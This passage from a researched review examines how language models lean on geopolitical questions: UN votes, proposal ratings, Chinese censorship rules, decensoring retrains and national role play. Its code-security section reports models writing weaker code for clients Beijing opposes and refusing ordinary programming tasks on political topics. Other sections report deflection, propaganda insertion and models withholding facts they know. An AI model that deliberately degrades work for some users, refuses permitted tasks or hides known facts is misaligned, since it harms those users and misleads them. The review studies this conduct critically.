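The models were less careful when the question wasn't openly political. Asked to name role models for 222 nationalities, they often named politicians. About 36% of these politicians in English and 42% in Mandarin were authoritarian, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. DeepSeek had the lowest authoritarian share in English, at 32.6%. The models may have treated "role model" as little more than "famous leader", but they could still recommend an authoritarian to a student who asks for someone to admire.

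### Votes at the United Nations

Models look much less Western when they vote on UN resolutions. In Chupilkin's study, which assigned them no country, the models voted on General Assembly resolutions from 1946 to 2025 that had passed without a unanimous vote. The simplest way to compare a model with a country is to code opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1, then calculate

S = 1 − Σ(m − c)² / 4N

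where m and c are the model's and the country's votes on each of N resolutions. Identical records score 1 and completely opposite records score 0. But GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, so its closest match was Timor-Leste, another voter that supports nearly everything.

Chupilkin therefore also used a method that political scientists developed to estimate governments' positions from their votes. It assumes that a hidden score lies behind each vote:

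Z = βθ + ε

Here θ is the voter's position on a single scale during one annual session, β is how strongly and in which direction the resolution divides voters along that scale, and ε is random noise. Each resolution has two cutoffs. A voter supports the resolution if Z is above the upper cutoff, opposes it if Z is below the lower one, and abstains if Z is in between. A vote on a resolution that separates Washington from Moscow therefore reveals more about a voter's position than a vote on one that has little to do with that divide.

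The method then estimates the positions, cutoffs and β values together from 841,403 votes by countries and 22,220 by models. To keep the scale comparable over time, it links resolutions that return year after year and assumes that positions usually change gradually. Chupilkin set the direction of the scale so that the United States scores higher than Russia, then measured each model's average distance from the Security Council's five permanent members.

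| | Resolutions supported, 1946–2025 | Average position, 2001–2025 | Nearest permanent member | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (US) | 97.3% | −0.167 | Russia (0.248 away) | 2.411 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (US) | 88.5% | −0.025 | Russia (0.144 away) | 2.269 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (US) | 77.8% | 0.240 | Russia (0.182 away) | 2.005 |
| DeepSeek (China) | 37.8% | 0.785 | France (0.408 away) | 1.459 |

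The Chinese model was closer to the United States than any of the American models were, and all three American models were closest to Russia. This contradicts a simple home bias. But all four models were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the UN Security Council, so the results don't fit a lean toward it either.

Chupilkin's explanation is that the models respond to the principles in a resolution, while governments also consider strategy and legal consequences. In 2020, for example, the Assembly passed a resolution on the right to food by 187 votes to 2. The United States voted against it, but all four models supported it. Supporting the resolution doesn't require sharing Russia's reasons for voting yes. And because the study uses adopted resolutions, it includes many texts that most countries already support.

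DeepSeek's position near the United States may come more from often voting no than from sympathy with Washington. It supported 36% of the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported, and about 39% of all the others. The United States also votes no often, so a model that opposes many resolutions for any reason will tend to end up near it. Claude Sonnet's support differed much more between the two groups, at 65% for the first and about 86% for the rest.

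Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models vote on 5,602 General Assembly roll calls from 1946 to 2012. They told each model that it represented a country but, unlike the Security Council tests, didn't name one. They measured how closely the models' votes matched those of 200 delegations using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side votes yes, votes no or abstains.

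GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a small Qwen2.5 model agreed slightly with the United States and disagreed with China. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with China and disagreed with the United States, which ranked 181st of the 200 delegations in agreement with it. All four models agreed more with delegations from Latin America and western and central Africa, though no agreement was strong. Even among Gemini's closest matches, most kappas were between 0.2 and 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement.

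The two studies disagree about OpenAI's models, but they tested different ones and gave them different inputs. Zhang and colleagues provided a description of each resolution, while Chupilkin provided the full text. Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an American model, and found it far from the American voting record.

### What a country's name does to a proposal

In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) told the same four models who supported a proposal, information that the UN prompts left out. He used two moderate proposals, one for a shared digital customs platform and one for a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. One sentence named the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter, and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The models rated each proposal from 0 to 100. In one version of the experiment they gave only a number, and in the other they added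 a short justification. Each average below comes from 20 ratings.

| | US support | EU support | Chinese support | Russian support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, number only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5, with justification | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
| Claude Sonnet, number only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet, with justification | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini, number only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
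| Gemini, with justification | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek, number only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, with justification | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

In the UN votes, GPT-5 had supported nearly everything that China and Russia voted for and the United States opposed. Here it rated a proposal about 14 points lower because China supported it. A model can therefore agree with much of what a government votes for and still mark a proposal down because that government supports it. *Poli-Bias* likewise found a pooled tilt toward the United States over China.

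When DeepSeek gave only numerical ratings, it didn't significantly penalize proposals supported by China or Russia, so the lack of a penalty for China may not be due to the model's Chinese origin. When it had to justify its ratings, it scored Chinese-supported proposals 13 points below American-supported ones, within the American models' range of 12 to 18. It wrote that Russian support "may signal ulterior motives".

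A lower rating for a Chinese source doesn't always reflect distrust. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models from the United States, China and France write 4,800 statements on 24 topics and rate how much they agreed with them. When no author was named, average agreement was generally above 90%, which the researchers consider evidence against "AI nationalism". That conclusion is too strong, because the models were rating text that they or similar models had written, much of it probably easy to accept, and DeepSeek's agreement with Grok 2's statements on Taiwan's sovereignty was only 56%.

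Agreement fell in all four models when a statement was attributed to "a person from China", and it fell most in DeepSeek. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was Chinese, because it expected a Chinese person to support the One-China principle. Grok 2 similarly lowered its agreement with an endorsement of universal public healthcare when the author was American. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models were judging whether a statement matched the position they expected from its author's country. This explanation fits the penalties in Chupilkin's experiment less easily, because the models' justifications there mentioned surveillance, data security and geopolitical trust.

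*We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of an "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. Russian was the most common choice other than English for almost every model and term, and GPT-5's choices resembled those of the Chinese models more than those of the other American ones. Several of the prompts were in languages such as Ukrainian and Georgian, for which Russian is a reasonable guess for both an aggressor and a neighbor, so the apparent shared suspicion of Russia may reflect the prompt languages.

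### Whether the lean is accurate

Some of what researchers call a Western lean could accurately reflect how governments behave. A model may rate Putin below Zelenskyy, for example, because Russia invaded Ukraine. Whether a study can rule this out depends on its baseline.

Chang and colleagues compared ratings with the middle of the scale and with other models' ratings. Neither comparison shows what score Xi deserves, so DeepSeek could be too generous, the others too harsh, or both. The two UN studies used countries' real votes, which show how closely a model matches a country but not whether a vote was right. Haslett and colleagues used people's survey answers to questions such as whether casual sex is justifiable. A model's lean on that question can't be defended as accurate, because the answer isn't a fact about any government's conduct.

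Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did use V-Dem's classification as an outside standard of conduct, and leaders who jail their opponents at least partly deserve a lower score. But the leaders are the same in both languages, so if DeepSeek's margin of 0.18 in English is about right, its margin of 0.05 in Mandarin is too small. Some of the questions also have little to do with democracy, and a dictator may well deserve a yes on whether a leader can get things done, for example.

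The endorsement experiment compared identical proposals with different supporters. This isolates the effect of the supporter's name but doesn't show whether that effect is reasonable. Chupilkin accepts that trust between governments can affect whether a policy works, and objects mainly to models adding this judgment unasked and without disclosing how much weight they give it.

The penalties are easier to defend for the cyberattack system, where sharing information with a hostile government could do real damage, than for the customs proposal, which concerned export paperwork and left national tariffs unchanged. In the number-only version, Claude Sonnet kept its large penalties for the cyberattack system but took only 8 points off the customs proposal for Chinese support and 1 point for Russian support. Gemini took 27.5 and 48.5 points off the same proposal. The models also treated American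 support mainly as a sign of credibility, although the United States has a long, well-documented record of electronic surveillance abroad, including of its allies.

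## The view that state content rules, not loyalty, explain the pattern

A company has to satisfy the government before it can offer a chatbot to the public in China. People who hold this view think this requirement explains most of what others call loyalty. Developers train a model to pass an inspection, and a foreigner who then asks it about Tiananmen gets an answer that sounds patriotic. If the rules are the whole explanation, the model should favor Beijing's position on the subjects they cover and treat China like any other country on the rest.

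### What a Chinese developer has to show

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4 forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, as *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes. Public services must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) from CEIAS, an institute for Asian studies in Slovakia.

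A national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025 sets out the practical details. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is an English translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. One group covers violations of socialist core values, which include promoting terrorism and pornography but also inciting separatism and harming "the national image". An appendix describes how to check a model.

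| What the check uses | Minimum size | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000, with at least 1,000 sampled | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, with at least 300 sampled | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, with at least 300 sampled | The model refuses no more than 5% |
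| Keyword library | 10,000 terms, with weekly updates | None |

The test questions that a general-purpose model is expected to answer must cover China's system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by training the model to refuse every question about China. The model has to answer questions about how China is governed without harming the national image, and the safest way to do that is to repeat the official account. This may explain why most recent Chinese models in Ozerov's study rarely refused political questions and often endorsed Beijing's position instead.

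CEIAS suspects that companies write the harmless questions themselves. If so, a model could pass while still refusing many harmless questions that resemble sensitive ones.

It is uncertain how strictly officials apply these rules. A catalog entry for the standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), classes it as "recommended". But the standard's introduction connects it to registration, and SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the 2024 document on which it is based as the benchmark for the security assessment that the Measures require. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax all helped draft the standard. *Attempting to Quantify Chinese Bias in Open Source LLMs* found that Chinese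 labs differed in how much they censored, which may mean that they have some freedom.

### Where compliance enters a model

Filtering starts with the training text. Under the standard, a developer must reject any source if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", then filter the rest using keywords, classifiers, spot checks or similar methods. CSET also translated a draft companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and warns that "safety" in it includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. Developers can also use preselected text, such as the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus, now in version 4.0, which Cowhig (2026) describes in *Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*. Developers may still use foreign text if they combine it reasonably with domestic text, so a Chinese model can still learn a good deal from English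 web pages.

Censorship fine-tuning, which comes later, is post-training that teaches a model to refuse, deflect or give an approved answer on political topics. The standard suggests using the test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It also suggests fine-tuning on examples that annotators have labeled for safety, and an auditor has to approve each one.

The hosted app checks what users type with keyword lists and classifiers that are separate from the model, and the service can suspend people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. SpeechMap, a public research project, recorded many errors when it tested Alibaba's commercial Qwen-Max and took them as a sign of an extra layer of censorship outside the model.

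Someone who downloads a model doesn't get those filters but does get whatever training put into the weights. The weights carry much of the censorship, because the 90% pass rate applies to the model's own output before any further processing, so a filter in the app can't raise it. The Measures don't cover applications that serve no one in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no provision on publishing weights. Alibaba may therefore have no legal duty to censor a model that a German company runs in Berlin. But the German company still gets a censored model if Alibaba builds one model for both markets.

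Tests of downloaded models support this. R1dacted, a study cited by CEIAS, found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 when researchers ran it on their own machines. Companies may have relied more on filters outside the model in the past. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* tested models in 2024 and found that Alibaba's Qianwen and a Baichuan model answered differently on Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable models, than on platforms for Chinese users. DeepSeek followed the Party line on both.

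### Refusal, deflection and doctrine

When a model refuses a question, the user at least knows that something is missing. A model can also deflect by answering a different question. When CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, how Australia views the international order, the model gave one sentence about Australia and then turned to China's commitment to peaceful development. Models can also recite doctrine, giving the official position as their own. Asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen 3.5 began by saying that Taiwan was "an inalienable part of China".

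Doctrine can also appear next to accurate facts. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026), from the American company Nous Research, therefore separates answers that replace the facts with the official line from those that state the facts and then endorse what the government did. A model can quote the official line without penalty if it attributes that line to the Party.

On September 28, 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions on subjects sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and internet censorship. A grading system sorts the answers into balanced explanations, official positions, evasions and refusals. According to a Czech report, Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds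 of the questions.

Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers to 70% of the questions and Mistral Small to 92%. The gap between these two Western models is almost as wide as the range among the Chinese models, so something other than Chinese rules also affects the score. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign AI" to governments and companies and benefits when Chinese competitors look bad, though according to Jarvis AI, Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers.

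In October 2026, CBS News reported that people had downloaded Qwen more than 3 billion times and that Airbnb and Uber use it. It also reported that the model doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong and has "no tolerance" for Winnie the Pooh, whom critics use to mock Xi Jinping. A model loyal to China would behave this way, but so would a model that only follows state content rules.

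An earlier study in PNAS Nexus compared nine models on 145 political questions. CEIAS reports that the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of them and the Western ones at most 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, they sometimes disputed the question's premise, left out important information or invented facts. Every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but origin made a larger difference than language. For ordinary writing tasks, Lim and Röttger found that language mattered slightly more than origin. That difference makes sense if censorship fine-tuning mostly targets direct political questions.

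### Whether the lean stops where the rules stop

Compliance with content rules and loyalty to China predict the same answer about Taiwan's status, so that question can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ on subjects the rules don't cover. If compliance explains the lean toward China, the lean should disappear on those subjects. If the model is loyal, it should still favor China, for instance when it compares China's railways with another country's or does a job for a Chinese client.

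CEIAS came closest to running this test. In April 2026, it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from food and geography to elections, protests and foreign policy. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far unnecessary material about China had displaced content about the country in question. A score of 2 or 3 counted as a failure. This table gives the failure rates on the ten most sensitive topics.

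| | In English | In Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |

Compliance with state content rules, narrowly understood, can't explain why a model praises the Party when asked about human rights in Estonia, because no Chinese rule requires it. Aleph Alpha found the same behavior in Qwen 3.6, which described censorship in the United States fairly evenly but ended by defending how China governs the internet.

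But the failures depended on the topic of the question, not on the country or whether it was China's partner or rival. Questions about cuisine, geography, education and most economic subjects didn't produce these failures unless they were about Taiwan. The training seems to have generalized too broadly. A developer teaches the model what to write when a question mentions protests or minorities, and the model learns to write it whichever country the question is about.

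The study is stronger evidence for this kind of overreach than against loyalty. CEIAS counted insertions of China but did not check whether the rest of the answer was fair, so it would have missed an answer that underrated Japan's economy without mentioning China. CEIAS also asked each question only once per language and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions.

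Some evidence in earlier sections is harder to explain by content rules. In Lim and Röttger's writing tasks, Chinese models were less favorable than American ones on issues about the United States. The Chinese standard doesn't require criticism of America, and it lists discrimination by nationality as a risk. Chinese news and the American models' own lean could account for the gap, but compliance with the standard alone can't. On the other hand, Martorell and colleagues found no sign that Chinese models were readier than American ones to help Chinese users gain power over Americans. Most of those requests were far from anything a Chinese censor would look for, so a loyal model should have favored the Chinese users.

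### Weaker code for Beijing's opponents

Programming is a better test of loyalty because a task such as building a login page has no political content. The security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the request mentioned certain topics. The share of its code with serious flaws rose from about 19% normally to 27% when the request mentioned Tibet.

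Lawfare points out that the 27% applies to one very specific request, for an industrial control system in Tibet, and that CrowdStrike gave no such figure for Taiwan or Hong Kong. The Risky Business version of the same article suggests that CrowdStrike picked the worst results. It also quotes DeepSeek's reasoning on a request from Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The reasoning includes the line "assisting them might be against policies" and then turns to the technical side.

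In *What's in America's Code*, the consulting firm Booz Allen used prompts that named a wider range of clients, such as an American federal agency, a bank, a human rights group and a journalist covering China. Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told they were working for the US government. All four also refused some tasks that touched on forbidden subjects. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* gives average refusal rates from 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro to 80% for MiniMax M2.5, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Taiwan independence and the Hong Kong democracy movement drew the most refusals. The refusals look like censorship carried over into programming. Booz Allen doesn't claim that anyone inserted the security flaws on purpose.

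Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, describes a more controlled experiment in which the company Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service 190 times for each of several clients, changing only the phrase that named the client. The service stores users' private text. Ready-made attacks broke into 70% of the apps for an American defense contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for neutral clients.

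The comparison between the two contractors is a country swap, a test that exchanges two countries' names and leaves every other fact unchanged, so the kind of client can't explain the gap. Chinese content rules also don't cover how well to protect an American company's passwords. Of all the evidence on Chinese models, this result is the closest to what loyalty would produce.

Another plausible explanation is "emergent misalignment", in which narrow training has unintended effects on unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike suggests this, and thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train its model to write bad code. A model that has learned to respond negatively to Tibetan independence might do slightly worse work whenever Tibet comes up. This is less plausible for the American contractor, because nothing in the content rules singles out American companies. Hirundo also tested only one model on one task, and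 chose that task because it had shown the clearest gap among 11, so the difference on ordinary work may well be smaller.

### What happened when others removed the censorship

Because Qwen's weights are public, other companies have tried to train its politics out. Their results look dramatic.

| Company and original model | What counted as a failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI, Qwen3.8-27B | Censored answers to 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
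| Nous Research, Qwen3.8-27B | Propaganda in answers to 803 prompts | 22% | 0.9% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Censored or Party-aligned answers to 500 questions | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Hirundo, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Censored, biased or propagandistic answers to 500 questions | 46.6% | 4.0% |

The first two rows start from the same model, yet one company found four times as many failures as the other. Interpretic asked in Chinese and counted any kind of censorship. Nous based its prompts on English-language sources and counted as propaganda only answers that adopted the official account, not plain refusals. Each company designed or ran the test of its own product, and as of November 1, 2026, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no outside replication of Interpretic's or Hirundo's results.

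Nous also checked answers for two to four facts from a source article. The average score rose from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5, although a model could score zero by contradicting a single fact. The retraining may have taught the model some of those facts, but Chinese models often leave out information they have already learned. CEIAS cites work by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's reasoning that were missing from its final answers. This would be expected if developers had added censorship to a model that had already learned the history.

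Retraining can't settle the choice between compliance and loyalty by itself, because enough training can remove either. It is more informative if removing the censorship also changes behavior that nobody targeted, which is why Hirundo's code result is relevant. After the company retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove its political alignment, none of the three main security gaps remained statistically significant. Luria calls this proof that the weakness is in the model's weights but doesn't say what caused it. A side effect of political training would explain the result better than a separate preference for Chinese clients. But in one of the other comparisons, the retrained model still wrote less secure code for the American contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo thinks the model now reacts to the type of organization.

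Removing censorship also doesn't make a model neutral. Nous set out to "reinforce Western values", and its test covers subjects like the free market, on which reasonable people disagree. Its propaganda score counts only the Chinese state's account, so a model that repeated the US government's talking points could get a perfect score.

### Content rules outside China

Chinese rules can affect models whose developers don't have to follow them. In *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) put questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan to models that European companies offer. Mistral Medium, a French model, denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, but in none of ten answers in French and English. American models denied it in 2 of 138 answers. Mistral Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tribute to the victims of June 4, 1989, sometimes citing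 Chinese law, yet Nous found propaganda in only 0.3% of its answers.

Chinese-language web pages have been censored for decades, so a model that learns Chinese from them may also learn the official answers. This is a more plausible explanation for a French model's answers than loyalty to China. A model may also learn the official answers from other models' output. Aleph Alpha found the Chinese Communist Party's line in 17% of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia, and attributes this to training examples generated by DeepSeek and Qwen. According to Jarvis AI, there were about 3,500 of these examples among 9.3 million. So few could matter if they covered exactly the sensitive subjects, but Aleph Alpha hasn't shown that they did.

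Russia also has strict limits on political speech, and since March 2022 its law has punished "false information" about the armed forces. That gives Russian developers an obvious reason to control what a model writes about Ukraine. There is much less evidence about how these laws affect the models. Salnikov and colleagues found that the older GigaChat favored American accounts of historical disputes, which doesn't suggest thorough control, at least over history. *Open-Weight-Modelle auf dem Prüfstand* (Stief, 2026) reports that the bank and technology group Sber released the weights of GigaChat 4 in November 2026, so outsiders can now run the same tests on a Russian model that they have run on Qwen.

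The United States also puts political conditions on models, though of a different kind. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order applies to government purchases, not public launches, and doesn't prescribe an official account of history. But officials decide what counts as neutral, and a company that wants federal contracts may adjust the model it sells to everyone. It is unknown whether the order has changed how any American model writes about other countries. Anyone who attributes a Chinese model's lean to regulation should at least consider the same explanation for an American model's.

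### Roles that the rules make hard to play

A model that plays Taiwan's president faithfully has to call Taiwan a sovereign country. Chinese regulators could treat that as separatism, and the standard's list of risks makes no exception for fiction or role play. The same problem arises when the role is a Uyghur exile, a Hong Kong activist or an American senator who attacks the Party. A Chinese model might refuse the part, or it might play a president who oddly welcomes unification, and the second response would look exactly like home bias.

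No good test of this view exists. Solopova and colleagues had Qwen 3.5-Plus choose Taiwan's actions in a crisis, but only in the role of an analyst. Other researchers have asked Chinese models about Taiwan without having them speak for it.

CEIAS found significant censorship in 81% of 160 answers about Taiwan, even though some of the questions concerned food and geography. Qwen 3.5, which did fairly well on other countries, failed 97.5% of the time. When CEIAS asked for each country's policy on Taiwan, the four models failed about 71% of the time in English and 95% in Mandarin, often because they substituted Beijing's position for the other government's. A model that can't report Japan's policy on Taiwan will probably struggle to play a Japanese foreign minister who has to defend it. Still, a role might make the task easier, since the words would then belong to a character.

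Researchers could test this view by comparing the original Qwen with a version retrained to remove the censorship. Both would play Taiwan's president and, for comparison, a Scottish first minister arguing for independence, and researchers would compare their speeches with real ones. If the original failed to match the real speeches only as Taiwan's president, and the retrained version matched them in both roles, the content rules would be the likely cause. To test for loyalty, researchers would have to choose a dispute that Chinese censors don't care about, such as one over fruit tariffs, and see whether the model still favored Beijing when it played the other side.

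## The view that the assigned role decides the side

People who think the assigned role decides the side argue that one line in the prompt can override any side a model already favors, whether because of home loyalty, a shared Western outlook or state content rules. They expect a model to write what a representative of its assigned country would write, wherever the model was made, so a Chinese model asked to represent the United States will argue for Washington.

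Almost everyone accepts that assigning a role changes a model's answers, but people disagree about whether the model's country of origin still affects them. If it doesn't, a Chinese and an American model should play China in the same way, apart from differences in skill, and neither should play its own country more sympathetically than a rival.

### The role-play theory

The best-known argument for this view is in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). A model predicts each new word from the text so far, including a prompt such as "You are the representative of China". In ordinary writing, a description of a Chinese diplomat usually comes before something a Chinese diplomat would say, so the model continues in that way. By this account, an everyday chatbot is also playing a role, because its hidden instructions describe a helpful assistant and the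 model writes what such an assistant would write.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser, because it doesn't commit to a fully worked-out part in advance. In their example, a model playing 20 questions claims to have thought of an object, answers the player's questions, and finally names something that fits, perhaps a guitar. If the player regenerates that last answer, the model may name a violin, because it never chose an object. Similarly, a model playing a Chinese delegate may have no settled position on a fishing dispute until it writes one. A second run may produce a different position, so one transcript is weak evidence of how a model plays a country.

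"Role play with large language models" concludes that a base model has no "true authentic voice" behind its characters, and that with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down". If this is right, the model has no underlying national loyalty to uncover. A user who gets a model to drop its Chinese role and praise Washington has only moved it into another role.

The theory allows origin more influence than this conclusion suggests. The prompt picks the character, but the character is built from the training text, so a model trained on little of China's reasoning about its own vetoes will produce a thin or stereotyped Chinese delegate. Shanahan and colleagues also focused on base models, while most tests of national roles use assistants, which developers have changed through post-training.

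### Roles on top of the assistant

Later work tries to account for post-training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes the "persona selection model", which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026. In this theory, a model first learns to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related worry that the Assistant may be a patchwork of many speakers and have whatever values they had.

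It then matters whether the model becomes the Chinese delegate or the Assistant plays the delegate. If the Assistant is doing the acting, its habits and default lean could affect the performance. Some evidence suggests that it is. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites work that compared a model's internal activity as it played different characters. The characters differed most along a single direction, which the researchers call the Assistant Axis, so the Assistant seems to have a special status among the model's roles.

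Models don't always stay in the Assistant role either. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Llama 3.3 drifted from that role over a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress. Traits can also spread between characters. *Story Imprinting* describes training a model on stories in which friendly, helpful people talk about crows in certain situations. The Assistant began doing the same, although none of the stories were about an AI.

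*R²A* (2026) separates two things that can go wrong when a model plays a role: it can settle on the wrong character, or it can play the right one badly. In simplified form, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | task, role) = Σ P(character | task, role) × P(answer | task, character)

where the sum covers all the characters the model might settle on. Suppose a prompt asks for a Chinese delegate. The model settles on one 80% of the time and on a generic, agreeable diplomat the other 20%. If the Chinese delegate would veto a certain draft 90% of the time and the generic diplomat 10%, the model vetoes it 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time. A model that always settled on the Chinese delegate but knew China's policy less well could also end up at 74%. The number alone can't show which of these happened, and neither requires any loyalty to another country.

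### A Chinese patriot on demand

Salnikov and colleagues asked four models which country's account was correct for each of 14 historical events involving the United States and China. The models could also choose both or neither. They were asked about each event three times, which gave 42 answers per model. The researchers then repeated the test after telling the models "You are a Chinese patriot" and asking for answers from the Chinese perspective.

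| | Chose the American account, no role | Chose China's account, no role | Chose China's account as a "Chinese patriot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81.0% | 19.0% | 95.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 28.6% | 23.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31.0% | 21.4% | 92.9% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71.4% | 14.3% | 100.0% |

All four models rarely chose China's account without a role, but almost always chose it after one short instruction to play a Chinese patriot. Their country of origin made little visible difference. The Chinese model chose China's account one time fewer than Llama without a role, and exactly as often as Llama when playing a patriot. The two models that had favored the American account most heavily chose China's account most consistently as Chinese patriots.

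Asking for fairness had much less effect. When Salnikov and colleagues told the models to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account slightly more often, at 83.3%. The role-play theory would predict roughly this result, since "unbiased" doesn't describe a particular person the way "Chinese patriot" does.

The Chinese patriot role also changed GPT-4o-mini's answers about disputes that didn't involve China. On 25 events between the United States and the Soviet Union, its preference for the American account fell from 76% to 40%, and its preference for the Soviet one rose from 16% to 48%. On 11 disputes between Britain and the United States, it never rejected both accounts without a role, but did so 55% of the time as a Chinese patriot. Neither set had a Chinese account to choose, so the model had to supply the character's attitude itself. GigaChat, a Russian model,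 chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time both with and without the role.

In disputes between China and the Soviet Union, the Chinese model, Qwen, was the least likely of the four models to choose China's account when playing the Chinese role. It did so 79% of the time, compared with 97% for GPT-4o-mini. With only 29 events, this difference may not mean much, but it is the opposite of what home bias would produce.

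The patriot prompt asked for the Chinese perspective, and the models gave it. Salnikov and colleagues describe this as a dramatic increase in bias, which is a strange description of models following an instruction. The models' default answers are better evidence of bias.

A prompt that only mentions a country has a much weaker effect. In *Poli-Bias*, telling newer models the user's nationality shifted their answers slightly toward the user's country overall, but the shift was statistically significant only for Qwen3.5-397B. Between 7% and 23% of the answer pairs moved away from the user's country. Ozerov's system prompts, which stated where a company was based, changed only some models' answers.

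### What happened when the labels were wrong

The accounts in the main test didn't state which country they came from. To find out whether the models were reacting to a country's name or to the content of its account, Salnikov and colleagues added labels such as "This is a position of China". In another version they swapped the labels, so that the American account was labeled as China's and vice versa.

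When the labels are swapped, both descriptions are false, and the models often answered that both positions were incorrect or misleading. The table shows how often they did so.

| | Correct labels, no role | Swapped labels, no role | Swapped labels, "Chinese patriot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.1% | 42.9% | 7.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.2% | 76.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
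| GigaChat-Max | 0.0% | 14.3% | 0.0% |

Salnikov and colleagues suggest that the swapped labels may have confused the models. The models may instead have detected the swap, in which case rejecting both positions was the right answer. The patriot role made all four models much less likely to reject both positions. It seems to have made them less critical as well as changing their side, perhaps because a patriot is expected to take a position.

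When the models played patriots and the labels were swapped, GPT-4o-mini chose "China" 57.1% of the time, Llama 40.5%, Qwen 71.4% and GigaChat 100%. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain whether "China" means the account labeled as China's or the account China would actually give. GigaChat either followed the label every time, and so endorsed American arguments labeled as Chinese, or ignored the label every time. The other three models were less consistent, which suggests that both the label and the content affected their choices.

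### What a near-perfect score can hide

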